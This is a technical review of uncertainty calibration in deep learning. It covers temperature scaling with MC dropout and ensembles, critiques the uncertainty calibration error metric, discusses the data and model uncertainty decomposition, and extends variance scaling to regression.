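| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 8.95 | 8.41 | 1.40 | 0.47 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-101 | 29.63 | 24.62 | 3.50 | 1.92 |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet-169 | 30.62 | 23.98 | 6.10 | 2.89 |

Most of the improvement in calibration comes from the temperature. On the ResNet-101, MC dropout alone reduced ECE by 5 points, a temperature alone reduced it by 26, and the two together reduced it by almost 28. MC dropout alone left the network nearly as overconfident as before. This may be because only the last layer had random weights, while the other hundred or so layers were still a single point estimate.

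After temperature scaling, the averaged predictions had roughly half the ECE of the ordinary ones, or less. This held for all three networks, but that is a small sample with only one figure per network, and differences of one or two points are small enough for the binning to matter. The extra accuracy of the probabilities takes little extra computation here because dropout is applied only before the last layer, so the rest of the network runs only once per image and the 25 passes repeat a single matrix multiplication.

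Laves and colleagues also compared temperature scaling with a confidence penalty, a term in the training loss that rewards high entropy. On a DenseNet-121 trained on CIFAR-10, the penalty reduced the ECE from 5.20% to 3.37%, and temperature scaling reduced it further.

### Gaussian dropout, and two uses for the result

A follow-up by Laves, Ihler and colleagues (2020) put dropout between all the weight layers and changed its form. With ordinary dropout, the output of a layer is a sum of many random terms, so by the central limit theorem it is approximately normal. Gaussian dropout skips the masks and draws the output $y$ from that normal distribution directly:

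$$y \sim \mathcal{N}\left(\sum_j w_j x_j,\;\; \frac{r}{1-r}\sum_j w_j^2 x_j^2\right)$$

Here $x_j$ are the layer's inputs and $w_j$ the weights. Laves and colleagues expected this to approximate the posterior better than ordinary dropout. Gal's thesis gives some reason for doubt, since its regression tests found practically identical uncertainty with ordinary dropout and a closely related Gaussian noise. The rate $r$ is now easy to learn because the formula is smooth in $r$, but Laves and colleagues kept it at 0.2 to study the scaling methods.

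They compared temperature scaling with vector scaling and with auxiliary scaling, a small two-layer network that takes the logits and outputs corrected ones. The figures are ECEs in per cent, computed for each class and then averaged (SVHN is a set of photographed house numbers):

| Dataset and network | None | Temperature | Vector | Auxiliary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-34 | 4.46 | 1.95 | 2.09 | 2.10 |
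| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-121 | 10.1 | 3.05 | 3.15 | 2.98 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-101 | 20.5 | 10.8 | 10.7 | 32.9 |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet-169 | 32.4 | 12.9 | 12.8 | 48.9 |
| SVHN, ResNet-34 | 2.37 | 1.47 | 1.44 | 1.34 |
| SVHN, DenseNet-121 | 2.91 | 2.06 | 1.96 | 1.51 |

The results are much the same as for networks without dropout. Vector scaling is barely better than a single temperature, and the auxiliary network helps with ten classes but overfits badly with 100. On CIFAR-100, the auxiliary network classified every calibration image correctly but left the test probabilities worse than they were without correction.

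Both papers test whether the corrected uncertainty is useful for rejecting doubtful predictions. They measure a prediction's uncertainty by the entropy of $\hat p$, scaled to the range 0 to 1, and discard every prediction above a threshold. As they lower the threshold, the error on the remaining images falls. Without a temperature, the error barely changes at first because few predictions have a high entropy. Adding a temperature makes it fall almost linearly, to below 1% in the 2020 tests.

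A temperature above 1 raises most entropies, so at any given threshold the corrected model discards more predictions, and that alone lowers the error. The tests show that the threshold becomes easier to set, but not that the temperature improves the choice of which predictions to discard. Showing that would require comparing the errors after discarding the same number of predictions from each model.

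The out-of-distribution test starts with a batch of 100 test images of the kind the network was trained on and gradually replaces them with images from another dataset, such as CIFAR-100 images for a CIFAR-10 network. Laves and colleagues wanted the mean entropy of the batch to keep rising as images were replaced. For some uncorrected networks, it stayed almost constant once more than half of the images had been replaced, but it kept rising when a temperature was used. They conclude that calibrated dropout uncertainty can robustly detect unfamiliar data, contrary to an earlier finding by other researchers.

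The plateau is odd, though, because the expected mean entropy of a batch should be linear in its share $f$ of foreign images. If familiar images have an average entropy of $H_{\text{in}}$ and foreign ones $H_{\text{out}}$, the expected mean is $(1-f)H_{\text{in}} + fH_{\text{out}}$ for any network that treats each image separately, with or without a temperature. So the plateau must come either from chance differences between the images in the batch or from images influencing one another, which can happen if batch normalisation stays in training mode. In either case, we can learn little from the batch mean about how well a threshold would pick out single foreign images.

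### Does the entropy derivation give the right temperature?

Guo and colleagues derived temperature scaling as the solution to a maximum entropy problem, and Laves and colleagues extend that derivation to dropout. They maximise the entropy summed over all passes and calibration images, under the same constraint on the average logit of the true class. The solution is $\text{softmax}(z^{(i)}/T)$ for each pass, with the same $T$ throughout.

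The form is right, but the constraint picks out a different temperature from the one that their procedure fits. As in the case without dropout, the constraint is the condition for the lowest NLL, and here that means the NLL of the single passes. The procedure minimises the NLL of their average. Writing $q^{(i)}_j$ for the scaled probability that pass $i$ gives to the true class of image $j$, the two objectives are

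$$\text{derivation:}\;\; -\frac{1}{nN}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log q^{(i)}_j \qquad\qquad \text{procedure:}\;\; -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} q^{(i)}_j\right)$$

In one the logarithm is inside the average over passes, and in the other it is outside. They coincide only if all passes agree.

Suppose a network with two classes is right on 80% of its inputs. On every input, half of the passes favour the predicted class by a logit gap of 6 and the other half by a gap of 2. Minimising the NLL of the averaged probabilities gives $T = 2.55$, at which the two kinds of pass have confidences of 91.3% and 68.7%. Their average is 80%, which matches the network's accuracy. Minimising the NLL of the single passes gives $T = 3.42$, at which the average confidence is only 74.7%.

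Single passes need a higher temperature than their average does, because averaging tends to reduce confidence by itself. Laves and colleagues describe minimising the NLL as equivalent to maximising the entropy, which is not quite true with more than one pass. In practice they calibrated the average, which is the better choice because people use the average for prediction.

For a single softmax, the NLL is convex in $1/T$ and so has one minimum. Dropout variational inference averages several softmaxes, and the NLL of that average need not be convex. For example, suppose the true class's logit is 6 above the other class's in one pass and 8 below it in a second. The NLL for that image is 0.693 at an infinite temperature, rises to about 0.76 as $1/T$ increases, then falls back towards 0.693. These effects should mostly average out over thousands of images, but trying a grid of temperatures is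 safer here than bisection.

### Can the temperature change a prediction?

In both papers, Laves and colleagues say that temperature scaling doesn't affect accuracy. Their reason, given in the 2019 paper, is that scaling "does not change the maximum of the output of a network". This is true of each forward pass, but scaling can change which class has the highest probability when the passes are averaged.

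Here are three passes over one input with two classes, A and B. The logit gaps in favour of A are 6, −2 and −2, so one pass is very sure of A and two lean towards B:

| $T$ | Pass 1 | Pass 2 | Pass 3 | Average probability of A | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.998 | 0.119 | 0.119 | 0.412 | B |
| 2 | 0.953 | 0.269 | 0.269 | 0.497 | B |
| 4 | 0.818 | 0.378 | 0.378 | 0.524 | A |

No pass changes its mind at any temperature, yet the prediction flips at a temperature of about 2.1.

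The two extremes show why. As $T$ goes to zero, every pass puts all its probability on its most likely class, so the average becomes a majority vote, which B wins by two to one. At very high temperatures the softmax is nearly linear, so ranking the classes by average probability is the same as ranking by average logit. Here A's average logit is higher than B's by $(6-2-2)/3$, or about 0.67, so A wins. Raising the temperature therefore gives more weight to the passes with large logits. If dropout comes only before the last layer, the average logits are close to those of the network with dropout off, so a high temperature moves the averaged prediction towards that network's prediction.

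When passes disagree, a higher temperature can also make the averaged prediction more confident instead of less. For example, if two passes give logit gaps of 6 and −2 between two classes, raising $T$ from 1 to 4 increases the averaged confidence from 56% to 60%.

How often predictions flip depends on how much the passes disagree. The best evidence comes from deep ensembles, which average several networks trained separately from different random starting weights. In *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles*, Fredsgaard and Schmidt (2025) fitted one shared temperature to ensembles of four or eight networks on four tasks. When they set aside 5% of the training data for the fit, the error rate changed by at most 0.04 percentage points. They leave MC dropout for future work, but its passes share weights, so they should generally disagree less than separate networks do. Temperature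 scaling can therefore change the accuracy of MC dropout, but the change is probably too small to matter.

A negative temperature in one run may explain an apparent counterexample in the same paper. On a two-class graph task, a shared temperature raised the average error over ten runs from 19.2% to 25.2% when only 1% of the data, or about 33 graphs, was available for the fit. Flips of the kind in the table are an unlikely cause. The increase is almost exactly what would result if one run had reversed all its predictions, since nine runs at 19.2% and one at 80.8% average 25.4%. A negative temperature would reverse them, and an optimiser that doesn't force $T$ to be positive can reach one when the calibration set is tiny.

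### Averaging first, then scaling

There is a simple way to rule out flips, which is to average the passes first and apply the temperature to the result. Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, call this pool-then-calibrate:

$$\hat p = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{\log \bar p}{T}\right), \qquad \bar p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\text{softmax}\bigl(z^{(i)}\bigr)$$

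The averaged probabilities now take the place of a single network's output, so everything proved for one network applies again. The predicted class can't change. In the example with three passes, the average of 0.412 becomes 0.478 at $T = 4$, which is closer to one half but still favors B. The NLL is again convex in $1/T$. The fit also needs less storage. For 5,000 images, 100 classes and 25 passes, it uses half a million averaged probabilities instead of 12.5 million logits. A reviewer of the 2020 paper by Laves and colleagues made a similar point, that temperature scaling can be applied to the predictive distribution of any model.

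Rahaman and Thiery were mainly interested in what happens if one calibrates each network separately and only then averages. They trained ResNets on CIFAR-100 and got these results:

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single networks, uncorrected | 70.8% | 9.8% | 1.17 |
| Average of uncorrected networks | 78.4% | 5.9% | 0.782 |
| Single networks, each with its own temperature | 70.8% | 2.1% | 1.07 |
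| Average of the separately calibrated networks | 78.4% | 13.2% | 0.859 |
| Average first, then one temperature | 78.4% | 3.4% | 0.770 |

Averaging well-calibrated networks produced a badly calibrated ensemble, even worse than a single uncorrected network. The ensemble was underconfident because averaging raised its accuracy by 7.6 points, while disagreement between the networks lowered its confidence by very roughly 5 or 6 points.

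They also prove that this has to happen. For two classes labelled 0 and 1, let $p$ be the predicted probability of class 1 and define

$$\text{DC}(p) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[(Y-p)^2 - p(1-p)\bigr]$$

The first part is the squared error that the model actually makes, and the second is the squared error it would expect if its probabilities were right. The difference is zero for a calibrated model, positive for an overconfident one and negative for an underconfident one. For an average of $N$ models with equal weights, a little algebra gives

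$$\text{DC}(\bar p) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\text{DC}(p_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i,j}\mathbb{E}\bigl[(p_i-p_j)^2\bigr]$$

The subtracted term is positive unless all the models agree. So if every model is calibrated and any two differ, their average is underconfident. The same algebra applies to dropout passes. The temperature from the entropy derivation calibrates a typical single pass, so averaging passes that differ would make the final prediction underconfident.

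Whether averaging improves calibration therefore depends on whether the single models are overconfident or underconfident. The networks in the 2019 dropout paper were very overconfident, and averaging reduced their ECE. Rahaman and Thiery tested MC dropout on networks trained with Mixup, which tends to make them underconfident. Averaging 20 passes increased the ECE from 6.55% to 7.59% on CIFAR-10 and from 4.92% to 9.05% on CIFAR-100. Such an averaged model needs a temperature below 1. In their experiments with ensembles, the best temperature was always below 1, which is a good reason not to restrict the fit to values above 1.

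Much of their work concerns very small datasets. With 950 CIFAR-10 images for training and 50 for calibration, an ensemble of 30 networks trained with Mixup had an ECE of 3.3% after pool-then-calibrate, compared with 13.9% for a similar ensemble without a temperature. The 3.3% is an average over many random choices of the 50 images, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points, so an unlucky choice can remove a good part of the gain.

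Scaling each model with a shared temperature before averaging, as Laves and colleagues do with dropout passes, worked about as well as averaging before scaling. The shared temperature left the individual networks slightly overconfident, just enough that their average was well calibrated. Fredsgaard and Schmidt later compared the two orders on their four tasks and found nearly identical NLLs, ECEs and best temperatures, though with only one random seed. They also confirmed that calibrating each network separately can worsen the ensemble's calibration. On CIFAR-10, separate temperatures raised the ensemble's ECE from 0.9% to 1.3%, while a shared one lowered it to 0.5%.

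Averaging first seems the better choice for someone who only needs the final probabilities, since it gives the same calibration and keeps the predictions fixed. Scaling inside the average makes more sense for someone who also wants to examine the individual passes, for instance to measure how much they disagree, because it puts the passes and their average on the same scale.

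## Does a calibrated probability give a calibrated entropy?

In their rejection tests, Laves and colleagues measured doubt by entropy instead of confidence. Confidence depends only on the top class's probability, while entropy depends on the probabilities of all the classes. To put problems with different numbers of classes on one scale, they divide the entropy of the averaged probabilities by its largest possible value, $\log K$:

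$$\tilde H(\hat p) = -\frac{1}{\log K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \hat p_k \log \hat p_k$$

This normalised entropy is 0 for a prediction that is certain of one class and 1 for a uniform one. Laves and colleagues then define perfectly calibrated uncertainty by analogy with calibrated confidence:

$$P(\hat Y \neq Y \mid \tilde H = q) = q \quad \text{for every } q \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

So inputs with a normalised entropy of 0.2 should be wrong 20% of the time. The uncertainty calibration error (UCE) measures how far a model is from this. It sorts the predictions into bins by entropy and averages the gaps between error rate and entropy:

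$$\text{UCE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\,\text{err}(B_m) - \text{uncert}(B_m)\,\bigr|$$

Here err is the fraction of wrong predictions in the bin and uncert is their average normalised entropy.

If entropy equalled the error rate, we could use it to reject doubtful predictions without searching for a threshold. Suppose a clinic lets a model read scans without a radiologist only where the model is wrong at most 5% of the time. The clinic could then send every scan with an entropy above 0.05 to a radiologist. But calibrated confidence already allows this, with a threshold of 95%, and the two scales can't both give the correct error rate.

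### Why the two targets conflict

Take a two-class prediction of 0.9 that is right 90% of the time. It is calibrated and its error rate is 0.1, but its normalised entropy is 0.469. With more classes, the entropy depends on where the other 10% goes:

| Classes | Other 10% on one class | Other 10% spread evenly |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.469 | 0.469 |
| 10 | 0.141 | 0.237 |
| 100 | 0.071 | 0.170 |
| 1,000 | 0.047 | 0.147 |

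The error rate is 0.1 in every row. With two classes, the normalised entropy of a calibrated prediction is at least twice its error rate, so a calibrated model has a UCE of zero only if it is always certain and always right.

Bench, Pfeffer and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning*, mention a justification for UCE in the limit of infinitely many classes. If the error rate is $e$ and the wrong classes share it evenly, the normalised entropy is

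$$\frac{-e\log e - (1-e)\log(1-e) + e\log(K-1)}{\log K}$$

which does approach $e$ as $K$ grows. It does so extremely slowly, though. For an error rate of 0.1, getting within 0.01 takes about 130 trillion classes. If the remaining probability sits on one class instead, the normalised entropy goes to zero.

The conflict also affects the choice of temperature. The earlier two-class network had a logit gap of 4 on every input and was right 80% of the time:

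| $T$ | Confidence | Normalised entropy | ECE | UCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.2% | 0.130 | 18.2% | 7.0% |
| 1.16 | 96.9% | 0.200 | 16.9% | 0% |
| 2.885 | 80.0% | 0.722 | 0% | 52.2% |

Anyone who picked the temperature by UCE would leave the network almost as overconfident as it was.

The natural counterpart of entropy in the data is the NLL. For the calibrated two-class prediction of 0.9, the expected NLL and the entropy before normalisation are both 0.325. Fitting the temperature of a single softmax makes the average entropy equal the average NLL on the calibration set, so temperature scaling already calibrates entropy in this sense, on average. Comparing entropy with NLL in each bin would be a finer check.

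### What the dropout results show

These are the results from 2019 for MC dropout, in per cent, with the ECEs repeated for comparison:

| Dataset and network | ECE before | ECE after | UCE before | UCE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 8.41 | 0.47 | 7.60 | 5.27 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-101 | 24.62 | 1.92 | 30.33 | 2.41 |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet-169 | 23.98 | 2.89 | 29.62 | 2.69 |

On CIFAR-10, temperature scaling nearly eliminated the ECE but reduced the UCE by less than a third. We can probably learn little about the network from the remaining UCE, because even nearly perfect probabilities over ten classes would produce a UCE of about this size. With 100 classes, the entropy of a calibrated prediction can be above or below its error rate, and these differences can cancel within a bin, which may be why the UCE fell much further on CIFAR-100.

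The conflict is clearer in the follow-up. Laves, Ihler and colleagues (2020), in *Calibration of Model Uncertainty for Dropout Variational Inference*, report a classwise UCE, which computes the UCE for each class and takes the mean. These are the figures in per cent:

| Dataset and network | None | Temperature | Vector | Auxiliary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-34 | 4.03 | 3.68 | 3.73 | 2.38 |
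| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-121 | 9.52 | 5.72 | 6.09 | 4.55 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-101 | 23.2 | 11.5 | 11.4 | 35.3 |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet-169 | 37.1 | 13.9 | 13.8 | 52.6 |
| SVHN, ResNet-34 | 2.07 | 3.47 | 3.43 | 1.85 |
| SVHN, DenseNet-121 | 2.47 | 5.08 | 4.88 | 2.46 |

On SVHN, temperature scaling worsened the classwise UCE of both networks. Laves and colleagues explain that scaling can slightly worsen a model that is already well calibrated, and suggest a larger calibration set. But the classwise ECE of both networks improved, for the ResNet from 2.37% to 1.47%. A poorly fitted temperature would be unlikely to improve the ECE. More likely, the temperature improved the probabilities and thereby moved the entropy away from the error rate, as in the two-class example.

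They also hypothesised that a single temperature would calibrate every class's uncertainty, because entropy depends on all the probabilities. But entropy doesn't depend on which class each probability belongs to. If a network swapped the probabilities of dog and fox on every photograph of a cat, neither the entropy nor the error rate would change. UCE therefore can't detect the class-by-class errors that Kull and colleagues found after temperature scaling.

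### The published reviews

The 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning rejected the paper. Three of the four reviewers rated it borderline and one was against it. Laves and colleagues published the anonymous reviews and their reply as an appendix. This is unusual, and it is helpful because the reviewers raised most of the important objections to UCE.

One reviewer objected that ECE is a biased estimate, that its bias varies from model to model, and that UCE has the same problem. The reviewer thought another biased metric would be harmful, and pointed to Widmann, Lindsten and Zachariah (2019), who had developed unbiased estimators for a class of multi-class calibration measures. Laves and colleagues conceded that fixed bins are a weakness and said adaptive bins could easily solve it. Adaptive bins would reduce the bias but not remove it.

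They defended UCE mainly by arguing that it avoids a worse defect of ECE. A model that always predicts 50%, like the earlier dog-and-cat one, has an ECE of 0%. Its UCE is 50%, because its normalised entropy is 1 and its error rate is one half.

The arithmetic is right, but the example is weak evidence for UCE:

- The constant model really is calibrated, and a proper scoring rule already exposes its uselessness.
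- UCE doesn't reliably penalise uselessness. A calibrated two-class model that is 80% confident on every input has a UCE of 52%, slightly worse than the constant model's.
- The penalty nearly disappears with more classes. On 100 equally common classes, a constant uniform prediction has an entropy of 1 and an error rate of 99%, for a UCE of 1%. The temperature-scaled ResNet-101 scored 2.41% on CIFAR-100.

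Another reviewer saw no clear connection between normalised entropy and the error rate, and called the basis of the method "very handwavy". In the paper, Laves and colleagues acknowledge that entropy doesn't generally match the error rate, and argue that less uncertain predictions should be wrong less often. That is a reason to expect entropy and the error rate to rise together, but not to be equal. In their reply, they add that when every class gets the same probability, the entropy is 1 and one should expect the prediction to be false. But with two classes, such a prediction is right half the time, as their own example of the constant model assumes.

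A third reviewer wanted evidence that entropy is better for rejection than thresholding the top probability. The reply promised this comparison, but the main text published with the reviews doesn't contain it. If the probabilities are right, the top probability is the better criterion for avoiding errors. With ten classes, suppose one input has probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 on two classes, and another has 0.7 on one class with the rest spread evenly. Their normalised entropies are 0.29 and 0.55, so a threshold of 0.4 accepts the first input, whose prediction is wrong 40% of the time, and rejects the second, whose prediction is wrong 30% of the time. Entropy may still be useful if the probabilities are wrong, or if people care how many classes remain plausible.

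### Data uncertainty and model uncertainty

The same reviewer pointed out that the entropy of an average mixes two kinds of uncertainty. Data (aleatoric) uncertainty can come from a photograph too blurred for anyone to tell a wolf from a husky. Model (epistemic) uncertainty can come from training the network on too few huskies to recognize one, and more training data should reduce it. Laves and colleagues had described the entropy as model uncertainty and agreed to clarify that it contains both.

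A standard formula separates the two. With $p^{(i)}$ for the probabilities from pass $i$ and $\bar p$ for their average,

$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N H\bigl(p^{(i)}\bigr)}_{\text{data}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N \text{KL}\bigl(p^{(i)}\,\|\,\bar p\bigr)}_{\text{model}}$$

The first term on the right is the average entropy of the individual passes. The second, the mutual information, measures how much the passes disagree and is zero only if they all agree. If every pass gives two classes 50% each, all the uncertainty is in the first term. If half of the passes are certain of one class and half of the other, the average prediction is still 50% each, but all the uncertainty is in the second term.

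Dividing every pass by a higher temperature always raises the first term, because the entropy of a single softmax rises with temperature. The second can go either way. Here are two passes that favour the same class by logit gaps of 6 and 2, with the entropies normalised:

| $T$ | Pass 1 | Pass 2 | Difference | Total entropy | Data term | Model term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.000 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.074 | 0.065 | 0.009 |
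| 1 | 0.998 | 0.881 | 0.117 | 0.331 | 0.276 | 0.055 |
| 2 | 0.953 | 0.731 | 0.222 | 0.630 | 0.558 | 0.072 |
| 4 | 0.818 | 0.622 | 0.195 | 0.855 | 0.821 | 0.035 |
| 40 | 0.537 | 0.512 | 0.025 | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.000 |

At low temperatures, both passes give nearly certain predictions, so the difference between their logits hardly affects the probabilities. At very high temperatures, both probabilities are close to 50%. Disagreement is greatest in between, but its two measures can change in opposite directions. From $T = 1$ to $T = 4$, the difference in probability grows from 0.117 to 0.195, while the model term shrinks from 0.055 to 0.035.

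Even the total entropy can fall as the temperature rises. In the earlier example, where two passes had gaps of 6 and −2 and their average became more confident, the normalised total entropy falls from 0.990 at $T = 1$ to 0.972 at $T = 4$.

In the table, the model term grows eightfold between $T = 0.5$ and $T = 2$, although the passes are the same, so a threshold on disagreement has to be tuned for each network, like any other threshold. This makes it hard to accept the view in *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (Pesaranghader and Li, 2026) that MC dropout and similar methods are valuable because their uncertainty estimates need no calibration with ECE.

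Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026), in *JUCAL*, argue that one temperature can't correct both kinds of uncertainty, since a model may overestimate one and underestimate the other. Their method adds a second number, $c_2$, which stretches or shrinks the differences between the members of an ensemble:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N \text{softmax}\left(\frac{\bar z + c_2\,(z^{(i)} - \bar z)}{c_1}\right)$$

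where $\bar z$ is the average of the members' logits. With $c_2 = 1$, this is ordinary temperature scaling inside the average. They try a grid of values for $c_1$ and $c_2$ and keep the pair with the lowest NLL on the calibration set.

Heiss and colleagues tested the method on ensembles of 5 and 50 fine-tuned language models, on six text classification tasks with either all or a tenth of the training data. It lowered the NLL by up to 15% compared with existing calibration methods. On all six tasks, the model term of the 50-member ensembles was smaller with the full training data than with a tenth of it, while the data term showed no consistent trend, which is how the two kinds of uncertainty should behave. They call this a preliminary version and used fairly large calibration sets. They didn't test dropout, although the formula would work for dropout passes too.

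It is less clear how much a temperature inside the average improves the choice of predictions to reject. Heiss and colleagues found that it consistently improved the ensemble's ranking of inputs for each class, while scaling after averaging had no effect on the ranking. However, *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP* (2026) reports that the order of inputs by entropy barely changed. Across 24 runs, most of which averaged several sets of weights, the rank correlation between the entropies before and after scaling was above 0.94. In one configuration the ECE fell from 19.3% to 7.9%. A temperature can evidently make the probabilities better calibrated while mostly the same inputs are rejected.

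### Later uses, and a replacement

UCE is still in use. *Improving model calibration with accuracy versus uncertainty optimization* (2020) adopted it early, alongside ECE, and *Galaxy Morphology Classification* (2026) recommends it as a more refined measure for problems with many classes. However, papers define UCE differently, so their values are often not comparable. *Natural gradient descent for improving variational inference based classification of radio galaxies* (2025) averages the error over samples from the posterior instead of counting whether the final prediction is wrong. Bench and colleagues halve the entropy for a two-class heart-rhythm task, so that a 50% prediction has an uncertainty of 0.5. For calibrated predictions, the halved entropy then matches the error rate at 50%, but not between 50% and 100%. At 80%, for example, the halved entropy is 0.36 and the error rate is 0.2.

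Two of Bench's co-authors, Thompson and Desai (2026), later tested the metric in *Extending confidence calibration to generalised measures of variation*. They drew random probability vectors and then drew each true label from its vector, so the predictions were perfectly calibrated. As they increased the sample from ten thousand to ten million, ECE fell towards zero but UCE levelled off well above it. This happened with three and ten classes, and with both equal-width and equal-count bins.

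For their simulations with equally common classes, we can calculate a minimum for that plateau. With three classes, the average normalised entropy is 0.76 and the average error rate is 0.39, so the UCE is at least 0.37 however the bins are drawn. With ten classes, the minimum is 0.13.

Thompson and Desai propose a replacement, the variation calibration error (VCE), which compares two entropies. Within each bin, it sorts every prediction's probabilities from largest to smallest and averages them at each rank. It then records how often the true class came first, second, third and so on. Suppose the averaged probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the true class comes first 70% of the time, second 20% and third 10%. Both lists have a normalised entropy of 0.73, so the VCE is zero. UCE would compare 0.73 with an error rate of 0.3.

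VCE also has a flaw, because entropy doesn't depend on which class gets which probability. A two-class model that is 90% confident but right only 10% of the time has a VCE of zero, even though its ECE is 80%. VCE therefore can't replace ECE, though it is a better test of entropy than UCE.

UCE is also the name of a regression metric from the same research group, described in *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)Calibration* (2025). It compares the squared error in each bin with the predicted variance. That comparison is sound because the expected squared error equals the variance if the predicted mean and variance are both correct.

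## Does the method carry over to regression and other approximate posteriors?

A regression model predicts a number instead of a class, such as a child's age from an image of the hand. Many such models output a normal distribution with a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$. They have no logits to divide, but dividing logits by $T$ is the same as raising every probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling, and that also works for a density:

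$$p_T(y) = \frac{p(y)^{1/T}}{\int p(u)^{1/T}\,du}$$

The exponent of a normal density is $-(y-\mu)^2/2\sigma^2$. Dividing it by $T$ gives the exponent of another normal density with the same mean and a variance of $T\sigma^2$, so a temperature of 4 doubles the standard deviation. Because the mean is unchanged, so is the squared error of the predictions, just as accuracy is unchanged in classification.

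The power form doesn't work for every density. The Cauchy density falls off like $1/y^2$, so at a temperature of 2 or more its power has infinite area and can't be rescaled to have area 1. Averaging over dropout passes causes a milder problem, because a power of an average of normal densities is generally not an average of normal densities. The usual solution is to approximate the average by a single normal distribution and scale that distribution.

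### Fitting the scale

Let $s = \sqrt{T}$ be the factor that multiplies every standard deviation. On $n$ calibration examples, the NLL is, up to a constant,

$$L(s) = \log s + \frac{1}{2s^2}\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \frac{(y_i-\mu_i)^2}{\sigma_i^2}$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best scale directly, without an optimiser:

$$s^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \frac{(y_i-\mu_i)^2}{\sigma_i^2}$$

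So $s^2$ is the average squared standardised error, where a standardised error is the error divided by the predicted standard deviation. If five standardised errors are 1, −2, 3, 0 and −1, their squares average 3, so $s = 1.73$ and $T = 3$. The model was overconfident, and widening its predictions lowers the average NLL by 0.45. At the best scale, the average NLL equals the average entropy of the corrected predictions, as it does for a softmax.

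Squaring makes the fit sensitive to outliers. The error of 3 contributes 9 of the 15, and without it $s$ would be 1.22. With 1,000 examples and normally distributed errors, sampling noise in $s$ is about 2%.

In *Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks* (2019), Levi, Gispan and colleagues proposed this scaling as a counterpart to temperature scaling. They call a model calibrated if, among predictions with variance $\sigma^2$, the average squared error is $\sigma^2$. To measure miscalibration, they sort predictions into bins by $\sigma$, compare each bin's typical error with its typical $\sigma$, and average the relative gaps.

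They tested it on an object detector that draws boxes around cars and people. The detector had learned from everyday photographs, and they fitted $s$ on about 6,000 road scenes and tested it on about 1,500 others. The factors came out between 1.1 and 1.2. These are the average relative gaps in per cent:

| Part of the box | Before | One factor | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal position | 16.5 | 8.3 | 6.0 |
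| Vertical position | 25.4 | 4.7 | 3.9 |
| Width | 24.4 | 8.4 | 12.6 |
| Height | 12.6 | 5.7 | 11.2 |

One factor did about as well as isotonic regression on the predicted quantiles, a method that Kuleshov and colleagues had proposed in 2018.

Levi and colleagues also found a serious flaw in the definition of calibration behind the 2018 method, which asks only that the true value fall below the predicted 75% quantile 75% of the time, and likewise for every other percentage. They replaced a model's standard deviations with random numbers, recalibrated the quantiles, and got an almost perfect score. The definition averages over all inputs, so predictions that are too wide can make up for others that are too narrow. (Their own measure has a blind spot too, since a model with the same correct $\sigma$ for every input scores perfectly. They therefore also report how much $\sigma$ varies.)

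*Calibration Tests Beyond Classification* (Widmann, Zachariah and Lindsten, 2022) uses a definition of calibration that covers both regression and classification. It requires that, among all inputs that get the same predicted distribution, the outcomes follow that distribution. This is a stronger condition than calibrated quantiles. Fitting $s$ guarantees neither, because it only makes the average squared standardised error equal to one, and the errors may still not be normally distributed.

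### Dropout regression on medical images

Laves, Ihler and colleagues (2020), in *Well-Calibrated Regression Uncertainty in Medical Imaging with Deep Learning*, applied the same scaling to MC dropout. On each pass $i$, their network outputs a prediction $\hat y_i$ and a variance $\hat\sigma_i^2$. The total variance over $N$ passes is

$$\hat\Sigma^2 = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N \Bigl(\hat y_i - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^N \hat y_j\Bigr)^2}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N \hat\sigma_i^2}_{\text{data}}$$

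and they multiply $\hat\Sigma$ by $s$, which scales both kinds of uncertainty by the same factor.

Laves and colleagues explain why $\hat\Sigma$ is usually too small before scaling. For one training example, the NLL is lowest when $\hat\sigma^2$ equals the squared error on that example. The network therefore learns to predict the size of its training errors, which shrink as it overfits, while its errors on new images stay larger. This is the regression version of the overconfidence that Guo and colleagues described. The disagreement between dropout passes could in principle supply the missing variance, but Laves and colleagues argue that variational inference underestimates that part of the variance as well.

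The four tasks were to estimate the share of tumour cells in breast tissue, bone age, the position of a surgical instrument, and the position and angle of a needle in a three-dimensional scan. In a talk on the paper, Laves and colleagues gave calibration errors for two of them. For the breast tissue, scaling reduced the error from 0.47 to 0.23, while a small auxiliary network reduced it only to 0.34. For the surgical instrument, both methods reduced the error from 0.08 to 0.07. These figures are presumably percentages, since the squared errors were around 0.02 or less. The abstract's statement that scaling "is able to reliably recalibrate predictive uncertainty" in all experiments fits the first result better than the second, though a model that is already nearly calibrated has little to gain.

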